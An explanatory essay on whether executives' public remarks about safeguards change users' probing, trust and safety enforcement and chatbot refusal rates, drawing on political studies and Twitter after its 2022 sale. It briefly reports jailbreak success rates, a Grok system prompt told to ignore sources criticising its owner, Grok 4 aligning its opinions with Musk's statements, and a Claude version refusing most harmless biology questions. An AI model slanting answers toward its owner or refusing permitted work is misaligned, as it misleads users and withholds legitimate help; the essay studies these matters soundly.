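# How executives' public attitudes to safeguards affect users, safety staff and the strictness of AI models

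## What a leader's signal is and how its effect can be measured

Companies that run social networks and AI chatbots limit what people may do with them. For example, a social network may forbid threats, and a chatbot may refuse to write them. Safeguards are these rules and the filters, training and human review that put them into practice. In public, executives sometimes describe safeguards as a duty and sometimes as a joke or a form of censorship. These remarks could affect how hard users test the safeguards, how readily staff apply them, and how much the chatbot refuses. These effects are difficult to measure, mostly because an executive who mocks a rule can usually abolish it too, and may do both in the same week, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the remark from the effect of the rule change.

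A leadership signal is a public statement or act by an executive that shows approval of, or contempt for, a safety rule. Suppose the head of a chatbot company posts a joke about how prudish its image filter is. The post is a leadership signal, but it doesn't itself change any rules, code or jobs. The executive could act more directly through a private order (telling engineers to loosen the filter by Friday), a written rule change (revising the usage policy to permit nudity), a staff cut (dismissing half of the people who review complaints) or a product launch (releasing a button that edits photographs of real people).

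In practice the categories overlap, because people can read any public act as a signal. Layoffs are the usual case. *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?*, from the technology newsletter Platformer, described rolling layoffs and policy rollbacks at Meta, Google, Microsoft and other companies. A layoff leaves fewer people to review content, and those who remain may also take it as a sign of what the company thinks of their work. Either effect could cause a later rise in missed violations.

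### How a chatbot's safeguards fit together

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce replies. Companies place safeguards at several points around the model. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described its safeguards in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Its safeguards staff start with a written usage policy, which they use to advise on training and to test models before release.

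Training gives the model its own tendency to decline requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes one method. The company first trained the model on worked examples that reason about the refusal policy. It then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, on both harmful and harmless requests so that the model would learn to tell them apart.

In addition to training a model, a company gives it a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's message. Engineers can rewrite the system prompt without retraining the model. Companies also run classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for particular kinds of harm. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt mid-conversation or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. It can also warn the user or ban the account.

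A classifier usually produces a score, and somebody has to decide what score is too high. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a filter for incoming requests, leaves that choice to the operator, who may block a suspicious request, log it, ask for clarification or pass it to a human. A company can therefore loosen enforcement by moving one threshold, without changing its published policy.

Probing means deliberately testing what a platform or model will let through. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should block. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies increasingly combine safety-trained models with filters on requests and replies, but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

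Trust and safety staff write and enforce a platform's rules. The Trust & Safety Professional Association lists their jobs in *Key Functions and Roles*. Policy staff decide what the platform allows. Operations staff apply the rules day to day and often manage outside contractors who review content. Engineers build detection tools, data scientists estimate how much material on the platform breaks the rules, and investigators trace networks of abusers.

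### How words could reach users, staff and models

A leader's signal affects users by changing their beliefs. Someone thinking of asking a chatbot for a forbidden image may worry that the company will ban their account or that other users would disapprove, and an executive's joke about safeguards could reduce both worries. The review article *Norm Perception as a Vehicle for Social Change* gives some general support for the effect on expected disapproval, because it finds that people take their idea of what is normal from selected sources, and that this idea guides their behaviour but rarely matches what others actually do. An owner with a large following is plausibly such a source. Public pride in a filter, however, might increase attempts by attracting people who enjoy beating filters. The outcome to measure is the number of attempts per active user, including failed ones.

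Staff have careers to think about, and they need to know whether anyone will back an unpopular decision. In *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current or former trust and safety professionals, most at manager or director level. The interviewees described heavy responsibility with limited autonomy, and said colleagues often saw them as a cost or as blockers of new products. One said layoffs were hurting morale within the teams. People in that position have reason to pay attention to their leaders' attitudes. In a University of Washington study quoted by Tech Policy Press, a worker suspected that companies were trying to find out "how little moderation they can do". These are perceptions, and neither set of interviews measured whether anyone enforced rules less.

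Experimental evidence also suggests that a leader's attitude does not always affect behaviour as expected. In accounting, "tone at the top" means the attitude to honest conduct that senior managers display. In *Why financial executives do bad things*, Rose, Rose and colleagues (2021) found that executives were willing to misreport earnings even under a finance chief who set a positive tone. A negative tone did not make it easier for executives to move from minor indiscretions to misreporting, although the researchers had reason to expect it would. Financial reporting differs from content review, but the result makes it unsafe to infer lax enforcement from a boss's contempt for safeguards. Better measures of enforcement are the share of reported violations that staff remove, how long they take, and the decisions they reach when they judge the same old cases again.

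A leader's public statements generally affect a model only when someone changes its training, system prompt or filters. That person may be following an order or guessing what the owner wants. Fortune (2025) reported that users found instructions telling Grok, xAI's chatbot, to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, said that an employee had made the change and that Musk, the company's owner, "was not involved at any point". If that is true, Musk did not order the change, but the employee may still have been guessing what he wanted.

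Web search is the one known way a chatbot can pick up its owner's public remarks with no employee in between. In July 2025 the software developer Simon Willison quoted a statement in which xAI said that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject and align itself with that. xAI then edited the system prompt.

### Measuring strictness

Strictness is how much a deployed model refuses or blocks, and it is better judged by the model's behaviour than by a policy document. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) commits the company to a "basic refusal policy", under which it trains and instructs its models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit seriously harmful crimes. That commitment does not establish how often the models decline. The usual measure is the refusal rate, the share of a fixed set of requests that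 a model turns down. Some companies instead publish the answer rate, the share that it answers. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports answer rates of 7% in one mode and 5% in the other on an internal set of requests that break xAI's policy. With users' jailbreaks added, the rates were 2% and 0%. Outsiders do not have the test set, so they cannot tell how closely it resembles what real users send.

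The set of requests has to stay fixed because refusal depends heavily on what people ask. *RAW* (2026), an analysis of logged conversations, shows that most safety-trained models refuse riskier requests more often. Refusal rates also vary by release. On the riskiest tenth of requests, the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 refused 11%, a November 2023 successor 42%, and the January 2024 version 26%.

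A single refusal rate can also hide which requests a model refuses. *RefusalBench* (2026) put the same 141 biology prompts, five times each, to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved alike, but version 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless research questions, up from 32.9%. The refusal rate on the riskier, dual-use prompts was already 100%, so the model became much stricter without blocking any more of the requests the safeguard was meant to stop. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which used different prompts and releases, newer Claude and GPT models refused less than their predecessors.

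Even a model's version number is not enough to identify how it will behave for users. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a model that refused, in all fifteen runs, to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about human populations. When researchers used the same version through the API, the programmers' interface, it gave a score of 25 every time. Ordinary tuning also changes how strict a model is. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that wrongful refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5% during the development of one commercial chatbot. If a change of that size happened by chance in the week of an executive's outburst, it would look very much like obedience to the executive.

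### Where a rise in harm comes from

One line of arithmetic keeps users, model and staff apart:

**harmful outputs left standing = requests × share granted × share not removed**

"Requests" counts attempts to obtain prohibited material. "Share granted" is the fraction of those requests that get past the model and its filters. "Share not removed" is the fraction of the resulting outputs that staff and automated systems leave in place. On an ordinary social network, "share granted" is close to one because users write the posts themselves. The numbers below are invented.

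| Invented case | Requests | Share granted | Share not removed | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 5% | 40% | 2,000 |
| Users ask twice as often | 200,000 | 5% | 40% | 4,000 |
| Model grants twice as much | 100,000 | 10% | 40% | 4,000 |
| Staff miss twice as much | 100,000 | 5% | 80% | 4,000 |

Someone who counts only the harmful images on the site sees the same doubling in each of the last three rows. In real cases, the terms will tend to change together. If requests grew by 50%, the share granted by a fifth and the share not removed by about 11%, the total would again double (1.5 × 1.2 × 1.11 is roughly 2). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so we can attribute about 59% of this rise to requests, 26% to the model and 15% to removal.

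The middle term, the share of requests the model grants, can change even if the model stays the same, because users may change what they ask for. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model grants 2% of plain requests and 20% of jailbreaks. If a sixth of all requests are jailbreaks, it grants 5% overall. If half are, it grants 11%. Sending the same set of requests to the old and new systems shows whether the model itself has changed. Outsiders can often do this, and they can count public posts. Only the company can see the refused requests and the removal decisions, so independent researchers rarely have all three terms.

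The identity also cannot establish motives. It can show that requests doubled, but an executive's joke is only one possible cause.

### Rival explanations

A confound is something else that changed at the same time and could explain the result. Five recur in disputes about platforms and chatbots.

| Confound | How it can pass for an effect of the leader's words | Data that would separate the two |
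|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous rule change | Staff and filters follow the new rule, whatever the leader said | Dated versions of policies, system prompts and thresholds, with old requests replayed on each |
| New feature | An easier tool brings more requests of every kind | Requests per user before and after launch, and in places that got the feature later |
| Press attention | Coverage tells people what the tool will do | Hourly requests set against the times of the leader's post and of the first reports |
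| Coordinated trolling | A small group floods the service | Requests per account, age of accounts, repeated wording |
| Changed measurement | The company or its critics start counting differently | One definition applied to random samples from both periods |

Several of these happened at once when users made a wave of undressed images with Grok. A change in measurement is the easiest to overlook. Prevalence, the share of content that breaks a rule or of views that go to such content, can fall because a company has narrowed the rule, even if the same posts are still on the site.

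### Before-and-after comparisons and natural experiments

The simplest test compares an outcome before and after the leader speaks. An interrupted time series improves on this by using many measurements on each side, so that an existing trend is not mistaken for an effect. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* cautions that a series with no comparison group rarely gives a clear answer, because reforms often follow a widely publicised incident and several are introduced together. Executives, too, tend to speak about safeguards when something has just gone wrong. The paper recommends using a longer baseline, adding a comparison series from a place without the change, and checking whether the effect fades when the policy is reversed, as a true effect should.

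A natural experiment provides the comparison group. *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions* (Craig, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an event outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed and unexposed groups, or into groups exposed to different degrees. Its example is Scotland's minimum price for alcohol, introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland with those in England, which had no such policy.

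The usual calculation is difference-in-differences. If forbidden requests per thousand users rise from 10 to 16 on the platform whose owner mocked the rules, and from 10 to 13 on a rival, the estimate is (16 − 10) − (13 − 10) = 3. These numbers are also invented. The method relies on what *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* calls the parallel trends assumption, which is that unobserved differences between the groups stay constant over time. This assumption is hard to defend for leadership signals. The rival's users read the same news and may have heard the joke too, which would make the estimate too small. If the owner's platform also launched a feature that week, the estimate would probably be too large.

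Public health researchers have tried to separate the effects of talk from those of policy. When Barbados taxed sugary drinks, sales might have fallen because of the price or because public debate drew attention to sugar. Craig and colleagues cite a study that examined the second possibility, a "signalling effect", by tracing events through television archives, interviews and sales data. A similar study of a technology company would use internal messages, interviews with staff and dated logs.

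The most useful part of such a log would be any period between an executive's remark and the company acting on it. If an executive mocks a filter on Monday and the company changes nothing until Friday, users and staff have four days to respond to the words alone. A model without web search should answer a fixed set of requests the same way throughout that time. If its answers shift on Tuesday, the most likely explanation is that someone has already changed the system.

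## Studies that separate a leader's words from the rules

The best evidence on the effect of a leader's words alone comes from politics. Politicians often attack rules they cannot change, or speak to people who do not work for them, so researchers can observe the reaction while the rules stay the same. None of this research concerns AI, and only the work on online sanctions concerns technology platforms. Still, the studies give a rough idea of how large such effects are, how long they last and who responds.

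### Followers

Brazil came close to an ideal test in March 2020. State governments were closing schools and shops and recommending social distancing, while President Jair Bolsonaro told the country that the coronavirus was a "little flu". The states set the rules, so his opinion did not change what they required. In *More than Words*, Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2021) identified when his message was most prominent by measuring how much front-page space four large newspapers gave it. The two dates that stood out were 15 March, when he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters at a street demonstration, and 24 March, when he called for a return to normal life in an official night-time address that every television and radio station had to carry.

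The researchers measured distancing with location data from about 60 million phones. For each of 3,975 municipalities, they had the daily share of phones that stayed within 450 metres of home. They compared municipalities where Bolsonaro's share of the 2018 vote was above the state median with those where it was below. Since both groups lay in the same states, a new state rule would apply to both. The researchers also allowed for the type of closure in force and for differences between poor and rich places and between rural and urban ones.

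In the ten days before each event, distancing followed similar trends in the two groups. From the day after, distancing in the pro-Bolsonaro municipalities fell by about 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points relative to the others, and the gap remained on the tenth day, the last in the analysis. Distancing averaged 37% over the whole period, so the drop was about 3 to 5% of the usual level. Card spending in shops rose in the same places while online spending did not, which suggests that people were going out more. The researchers found no effect in a placebo test on Bolsonaro's other official addresses, in which he had not attacked distancing, so his supporters were apparently reacting to the message and not just to seeing him on television.

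The main weakness of this design is that it measures only the gap between two groups. Some of that gap could come from Bolsonaro's opponents, who may have stayed at home more because he annoyed or frightened them. The researchers also had no data on how strictly local police applied the rules, so part of the apparent effect on followers could have come from police in pro-Bolsonaro towns relaxing enforcement after the speech. Ajzenman and colleagues also report a rise in COVID-19 cases about six days after the events, but that result is much less certain because Brazil was testing few people and 95% of the daily municipal counts were zero. The journal version by Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023) again reports the fall in distancing and the rise in card spending.

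People might have gone out because Bolsonaro persuaded them that the virus was harmless, or because they now expected less disapproval from others. The phone data cannot distinguish between these explanations. An experiment in Pittsburgh isolated the second. In the 2016 presidential election, Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area, but Hillary Clinton won the county at its centre. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, told each of 1,600 local participants one of these two facts, chosen at random. They then offered each participant a cash bonus for authorising a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation. Half of the participants expected their choice to stay anonymous, while the researchers led the other half to think that fellow participants from the area would see it.

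| Share who authorised the donation | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 30% | 31% |
| Visible to others from the area | 20% | 33% |

The election news raised donations made in public by 13 points, eliminating the gap between public and private donations, but had no effect on those made in private. It seems to have made people more comfortable showing hostility to immigrants without making anyone more hostile.

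Bursztyn and colleagues explain the result with a simple model. Someone who privately favours a stigmatised act will avoid it in public if

**V < M(1 − 2P)**

Here V is what the person gains from the act itself, M reflects how much they care about approval, and P is the share of other people they believe hold the same view. The right-hand side is the social pressure against acting, which shrinks as P rises and disappears when P reaches one half. On average, participants who heard that Clinton had won thought 42.6% of local voters shared an anti-immigrant view, while those who heard that Trump had won thought 50.1% did. With these averages, the pressure falls from about 0.15M to zero, so a fairly small change in belief can lead many more people to act. However, the researchers asked about beliefs after the donation, and some people may have adjusted their answers to justify what they had just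 done.

News of this kind also affects how onlookers treat donors. In a second experiment, about 1,800 self-identified Democrats each divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to someone who had donated publicly in an area that Trump won than in one that Clinton won, presumably because the donor in the Trump area might only have been going along with local opinion. When the donation was private, the local winner made no difference.

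The Pittsburgh experiment gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Brazilian study because it randomly assigned what participants heard, but it is less relevant to leaders' speech because it varied news about an election result rather than anything Trump said. An election result combines many private opinions, so people should learn less about what others think from an executive's joke, which reveals only one person's opinion. Bursztyn and colleagues also mention that powerful people can change a norm by refusing to honour the rewards and punishments that uphold it, and they cite historical research on Genoese merchants as an example. An executive who laughs at a rule fits this description better, since the same person can also decide whether anyone is punished for breaking it.

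### Enforcers

Traffic police are a better parallel for trust and safety staff than voters are, because officers apply rules that other people wrote. Some violations, such as speeding caught by radar, leave them almost no choice, while others, such as an "improper" lane change, depend on judgement. Content reviewers have the same mixture of obvious and borderline cases. If a leader's words can change how strictly people enforce an unchanged rule, the effect should appear in the borderline cases.

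Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf (2021), in *Whistle the Racist Dogs*, studied traffic stops around Trump's 2015–2016 campaign rallies. As a candidate, he had no authority over any police force, and his visits did not change traffic law. Using records of nearly 12 million stops in 142 counties that hosted at least one rally, the researchers compared the 30 days after a rally with the 30 days before. They used other counties on the same dates to account for national changes. Before a rally, 18.65% of stopped drivers were Black. Afterwards, the share rose by 0.94 percentage points, or about 5%. The increase began immediately, lasted for a month and disappeared after about two months.

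The increase occurred only in stops made on grounds that officers can interpret. Stops that followed a radar reading, a collision, an unfastened seat belt or an expired tag did not change. This result is the most informative about enforcement because it also counts against the idea that Black drivers had started to drive differently. A change in their driving would probably have led to more crashes, arrests and road deaths among them, but the researchers found no increase in any of these. The total number of stops also stayed the same.

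A police chief or mayor might have changed the patrols after the rally, in which case officers were following orders. To test this, Grosjean and colleagues compared each officer's stops before and after the rally, and still found an increase. The increase also appeared among state troopers, who are less exposed to local politics. The data did not show where in a county each stop took place, so some officers may have patrolled different neighbourhoods after the rally. Events held by Clinton and by Ted Cruz, Trump's main Republican rival, had no effect on stops, so crowds and disrupted traffic are an unlikely explanation.

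The increase came from officers who had already been harsher on Black drivers, while officers of average bias did not respond to the rallies. Grosjean and colleagues estimated each officer's prior bias from how often the officer ticketed Black and White drivers in similar circumstances. The harsher officers reacted more strongly when Trump's speech focused on crime, drugs and Mexico, but not when it focused on trade or the economy.

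A rally combines a speech with a crowd, local news coverage and a sense of being on the winning side. The researchers therefore went back to an online experiment from 2016 in which participants read statements by Trump or by other candidates. After reading Trump's remarks about Mexican migrants bringing drugs and crime, participants who were already prejudiced became more inclined to see Black people as violent, while the views of those without that prejudice did not change. The experiment separated the effect of the words from the other effects of a rally, but it measured opinions rather than conduct.

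In his speeches, Trump openly attacked Hispanic immigrants and said little against Black Americans, yet stops of Hispanic drivers did not rise. Grosjean and colleagues argue that talk of crime triggers an older and deeper stereotype about Black people. They may be right, but a theory in which a speech about one group can explain conduct towards another is hard to refute, and nobody could have used it to predict which drivers would be stopped more often.

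The estimate has been fairly steady across versions of the study. In an October 2020 draft, Grosjean, Masera and Yousaf (2020) put the increase at 4.2%. A later version with 35 million stops, *Inflammatory Political Campaigns and Racial Bias in Policing*, put it at 5.74%, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published an article under that title in 2023. These versions come from the same project, so they are not independent replications. The estimated number of extra stops has changed much more. ProMarket's *Police Stops of Black Drivers Increase Following Trump Rallies New Study Suggests* (2020) gave nearly 30,000 in the month after the rallies, while the May 2021 draft gave about 12,000. The stops in the data account for only 5,470 of these, and the researchers extrapolated the rest to rallies and police forces for which they had no records.

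A different study of Trump rallies shows why a good comparison matters. Political Science Now's *The Trump Effect* described an increase in hate-motivated incidents in counties that hosted a rally. Lilley and Wheaton re-examined the correlation and, as Grosjean and colleagues note, found that it disappeared once they accounted for population. Counties with more people tend to get more rallies and more incidents of every kind. The police study avoids this problem because its main analysis uses only counties that hosted a rally and compares each with itself.

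Research inside workplaces would seem to be closer still to the situation of trust and safety staff, but much of it has trouble showing that managers' attitudes affect employees' conduct, even when the two are strongly correlated. Researchers on ethical leadership commonly ask employees how principled their managers are. Those who study safety climate, meaning employees' shared sense of how seriously management takes safety, ask about management's attitude to accidents and precautions. If they also ask the same employees about misconduct or injuries, someone who is unhappy at work may answer both questions negatively. Accidents can also change employees' opinions of management, because people who have just seen one will probably think management is less committed to preventing them.

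Experiments avoid this by deliberately varying the leader's attitude. Rose and colleagues did so in their accounting experiment and found that a finance chief's negative tone did not lead executives from small indiscretions to misreporting. This result conflicts with the police study less than it first appears to. Misreporting earnings is a serious act that an executive knows to be wrong, while an officer who stops one more driver for a vague traffic offence can easily believe the stop was justified. A reviewer is like the officer when leaving up a borderline post, and more like the executive when ignoring an explicit threat.

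### Sanctions without a leader's words

When executives turn against a rule, enforcement of it often weakens at about the same time, so it helps to know how much users respond to enforcement when no prominent person is publicly praising or attacking it. In June 2020 Reddit closed about 2,000 of its discussion communities, called subreddits, over hateful and abusive content. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, followed 16,828 regular commenters from 15 of the most popular closed subreddits for seven months before and seven months after the closures. They compared them with a similar number of regular commenters from large general subreddits about news, politics and everyday questions.

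After the ban, 15.6% of the regulars from the closed communities stopped commenting on Reddit altogether, against about 1.8% of the comparison group. Those who stayed became slightly less toxic, by 4.1% on average, according to software that rates how offensive comments are, but toxicity rose by more than 70% among about 5% of users. Most of these more toxic users did not post much more or attract much more attention, which limited the damage.

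*The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same ban, had no comparison group and estimated the fall in toxicity at 6.6%. More than a third of that fall disappeared in the later analysis, which accounted for changes elsewhere on Reddit. *The Great Ban* also found that in 14 of the 15 communities, the people who left had been more toxic than those who stayed. A site can therefore become more civil without anyone changing their behaviour. Likewise, a site that readmits banned users can become more toxic even if its existing users ignore what the owner says.

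Reddit announced its ban along with a new content policy. Blocks on the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers whose users can message each other, are closer to a silent ban. The administrator of one server can block another server. In *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*, Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) examined 214 such blocks. They tracked 661 accounts that had communicated with the other server before the block and matched them with similar accounts that no block had affected. People on the blocked servers posted less afterwards, but people on the blocking servers posted as much as before. The researchers found no effect on toxicity in either group.

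Users in the Fediverse usually are not told about a block or the reason for it. They lose part of their audience, which gives them a reason to post less, but they do not learn which of their posts caused offence. Colglazier and colleagues therefore expected little effect on toxicity. But with only 661 accounts, they might well have missed a change as small as the one on Reddit.

A message about acceptable conduct can also change what people post when the sanction stays the same. Cima and colleagues describe a randomised test on Twitter in which some users saw a warning when they were about to post an offensive tweet. The warnings reduced toxic tweets overall, although a small minority of users responded by making their tweets worse. These were automated warnings shown to individual users as they posted, which is very different from an owner speaking to millions.

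### What carries over to technology companies

The police study suggests comparing borderline cases with obvious violations inside a company. If an executive's contempt for safeguards weakens enforcement by changing staff attitudes, reviewers should become more lenient in borderline cases but still remove obvious violations. A classifier with a fixed threshold should not change, just as speed radar did not in the police study. If removals fall equally in both categories, the more likely causes are dismissals, a new instruction or an altered threshold. A company that keeps its old review decisions could make this comparison in an afternoon.

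In Brazil and in the police study, a leader's words changed behaviour by about 5% or less. In the previous section's invented example, 5% more requests and a 5% higher rate of missed results would raise the remaining harmful outputs from 2,000 to 2,205, or by about 10%. A doubling, or a sudden surge like the one in slurs on Twitter after its sale in October 2022, would need another explanation.

Public conduct may be an exception. In Pittsburgh, visible donations rose from 20% to 33%, while anonymous ones did not change. Typing a forbidden request into a private chat is much like donating anonymously, because no peers are watching, whereas a request in a public thread has an audience. If expected disapproval is what holds people back, an executive's mockery of safeguards should increase public requests much more than private ones. Fear of losing an account, by contrast, applies in private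 too, and none of these studies tested it.

Companies differ from politics mainly in the leader's power over people's jobs. Trump could not dismiss a county's traffic officers in 2016, and Bolsonaro did not set the states' distancing rules. A chief executive can dismiss the whole review team, and its members know that. They may therefore respond more strongly to an executive's remark than police officers did to Trump's, but partly out of obedience or fear, which makes the remark work much like an order. But the officers who responded to Trump were those already inclined to act that way. Many people go into trust and safety because they believe in the rules, and some of them might enforce more firmly, or resign, when an executive ridicules their work. The effect on a given team probably depends on how many members already thought the rule was silly.

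The effect of a rally wore off within about two months, and a company that looked only at annual figures could miss an effect that brief. It would also be hard to measure the effect of an executive who posts about safeguards every day, because the company would have no quiet period to use as a baseline.

In Brazil, researchers could also compare thousands of municipalities, while a platform has a single owner whose remarks reach everyone at once. A company could come closest to the Brazilian design by comparing users who followed the executive's account before the remark with those who did not. Both groups would face the same rules, filters and features, so a gap that opened only after the remark would be hard to attribute to a change in any of them. Followers might still take up new features faster or slower than other users, and the comparison would miss people who heard the remark on the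 news.

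## Twitter after its sale in October 2022

Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion on 27 October 2022, became its chief executive and fired many of its top managers. He had already said that he wanted looser moderation. The written rules stayed the same over the next two days, so any immediate change in what people posted must have had another cause. Possible causes are Musk's earlier statements, the firings and users' knowledge that he now had the power to change any rule. The leaders in the political studies mostly lacked that power.

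### The first 48 hours

On 28 October the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that tracks hostile material online, announced that use of the n-word on Twitter had risen over the previous 12 hours to nearly 500% above its usual level. It also reported posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board, urging people to spread slurs, and concluded that "bad actors are trying to test the limits". IBTimes UK's *'N-word' usage on Twitter spikes 500% after Musk's takeover* reprinted the announcement.

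Some users openly probed Twitter's rules. According to B&T's *N-Word Usage Has Jumped by 500% Since Elon Musk Bought Twitter*, some ran "tests" by posting the former names of prominent transgender people. Another user posted a video glorifying Nazi Germany, remarked on having heard about "some changes around here", and got more than 400 likes.

Yoel Roth, Twitter's head of safety and integrity, replied on 30 October that the policies had not changed and that an organised group was trying to make people think they had. As evidence, he said that just 300 accounts had posted more than 50,000 tweets containing the same slur (Engadget, *Twitter was targeted by a coordinated trolling campaign following Musk takeover*). Roth later wrote that Twitter had removed 1,500 accounts, but that these did not represent 1,500 people because many were "repeat bad actors" (Fortune, 2022).

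Benton, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Spikes on Twitter After Elon Musk Acquires the Platform*, counted tweets containing any of several slurs. In the week before the sale, the average never exceeded 84 an hour. Between midnight and noon on 28 October, they found 4,778, or nearly 400 an hour. A few hundred accounts could easily have caused this first spike, since 300 accounts posting 16 such tweets each would have been enough.

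The following week's figures suggest that other people joined in. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found more than 26,000 uses of the n-word that week, three times the average for 2022. According to Fortune, it also found that a slur against transgender people was up 53% on the yearly average and one against gay men was up 39%. A campaign built around one slur would explain why that slur rose much more than the others. The smaller rises look more like a change among a wider group of users, although trolls may have used those words too.

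Roth's count and the Center's are hard to reconcile. If both counts concern the n-word, 300 accounts posted nearly twice as many tweets containing it within a few days as the Center found on the whole site in a week. The most likely explanation is that Twitter had deleted most of the campaign's tweets before the Center searched for them. In that case, Roth's staff were still enforcing the rules under the new owner, and outside researchers missed many of the tweets testing those rules because they could count only the ones that were left.

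Even if the trolls were few and organised, they may still have been responding to Musk. Coordination explains how so many slurs arrived at once, but the organisers presumably chose that weekend because of the sale. Benton and colleagues suggested that users may have assumed slurs would no longer get them banned, or may have been celebrating. The accounts Roth described fit celebration somewhat better, because someone who keeps several accounts instead of posting from their usual one probably still expects to lose a few to bans.

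### Counting hate speech over months

Two studies by overlapping teams followed Twitter for longer. The first, by Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, covered 2022. The second, by Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, continued to 9 June 2023, when Musk's time as chief executive was ending. (Musk renamed Twitter X that July.)

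Both studies used the same basic method. Twitter carried too many tweets for the researchers to collect them all, so they picked five random five-minute windows from each day of 2022. From these windows they collected tweets containing words from a list of hateful terms. They had built the list from the vocabulary of hateful communities on Reddit, keeping only words that three people had rated as hateful. The first study's list had 49 words.

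Keywords alone don't identify hatred reliably, because people also quote slurs, object to them, or use them affectionately about themselves. The researchers ran each tweet through Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. They kept tweets that scored above 0.7 for toxicity and discarded those above 0.3 for sexual content, many of which were pornography. In the second study, they checked 100 random posts by hand before filtering and another 100 after. The number that were clearly harmful rose from 44 to 91.

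Finally, the researchers collected posts containing very common words, such as "thing", as a baseline to show whether people were simply posting more of everything. The 4.7 million posts in the 2025 study are this baseline, and the sample of hateful posts was only about 3,000.

| | 2023 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022 | January 2022 to 9 June 2023 |
| Hateful posts sampled across the site | 4,437 | About 3,000 |
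| Baseline posts | 4.9 million | 4.7 million |
| Change in volume of hateful posts | About double just after the sale | About 50% higher on average |
| Separate study of individual users | 195 people, whose hateful share quadrupled | None |

The quadrupling and the doubling come from different parts of the first study. For the quadrupling, the researchers found 195 people who had posted hateful tweets between 1 October and 29 November 2022 and collected all 143,542 of their tweets from that period. The average share of hateful tweets in these people's daily output quadrupled immediately after the sale. It then fell, but still tended to reach levels above the previous month's peak. The doubling was in the number of hateful tweets across the whole site.

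The 195 users are the most direct evidence that existing users changed their behaviour, but the way the researchers chose them probably exaggerates the change. Hateful tweets were more common after the sale, so more users would have entered the sample because of a tweet they posted after it. Even if each user had posted hateful tweets in only one week of the two months, the later weeks would look worse. Choosing users by what they posted in September and following them forward would have been better. The researchers also excluded anyone with 3,200 or more tweets, the most that Twitter's data service would return for one account, so the result does not come from the most prolific posters.

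The doubling must have come largely from accounts outside the campaign that Roth described, because most of that campaign seems to be missing from the site-wide sample. The sample's five five-minute windows cover about 1.7% of a day. If the campaign's 50,000 tweets had still been online and spread evenly over time, the sample should have included about 870 of them, from at most 300 accounts. But its 4,437 hateful tweets came from 4,259 accounts, so very few accounts appear more than once. Presumably Twitter had deleted most of the campaign's tweets, or they came in bursts between the windows. Some of the other accounts may have been automated, since accounts that posted hateful tweets scored higher after the sale on a program that detects bots.

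The second study found a smaller rise for two main reasons. The researchers removed a slur against people with intellectual disabilities from the word list, because people often used it to insult opponents without attacking any particular group. They also note that hateful posts were already more common in the weeks just before the sale. An expert at Science Media Centre Spain considered the paper more robust because it covered a longer period. A longer period makes a brief spike less important, but it also includes many more events unrelated to what Musk said.

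The researchers estimated an average of 2,179 hateful posts a week before the sale and 3,246 after it, an increase of 49%. Baseline posts rose by only 8%, so hateful posts became about 38% more common relative to baseline posts. Hateful posts peaked during a week in April 2023, when people were boycotting the beer brand Bud Light over an advertisement featuring a transgender woman. Without that week, the increase in hateful posts was 44%.

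The data for 2023 are more limited because the researchers lost access to Twitter's data service partway through the project. They had only one five-minute window a day for the 2023 baseline, and cut their 2022 data by 80% to match. They still found increases in all three categories large enough to measure: 42% for racist posts, about 30% for homophobic ones and 260% for transphobic ones. The homophobic increase is the least certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out reposts and replaced the toxicity score with one for attacks on identity groups. Many of the homophobic posts consisted of a username followed by a slur, which the second score did not count as an attack on a group.

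### What caused the increase

The 2023 paper says its methods "cannot prove a causal relationship" between the takeover and the level of hate speech. The 2025 paper says outsiders knew too little about X's internal policies, staffing and priorities to draw firm causal conclusions.

Many other changes could have contributed to the rise in hateful posts. The United States held midterm elections less than two weeks after the sale. Twitter reinstated influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate, which alone could have raised the count. In April 2023 it removed protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Transphobic posts rose the most, so that rule change and the beer boycott may explain a good part of the overall rise.

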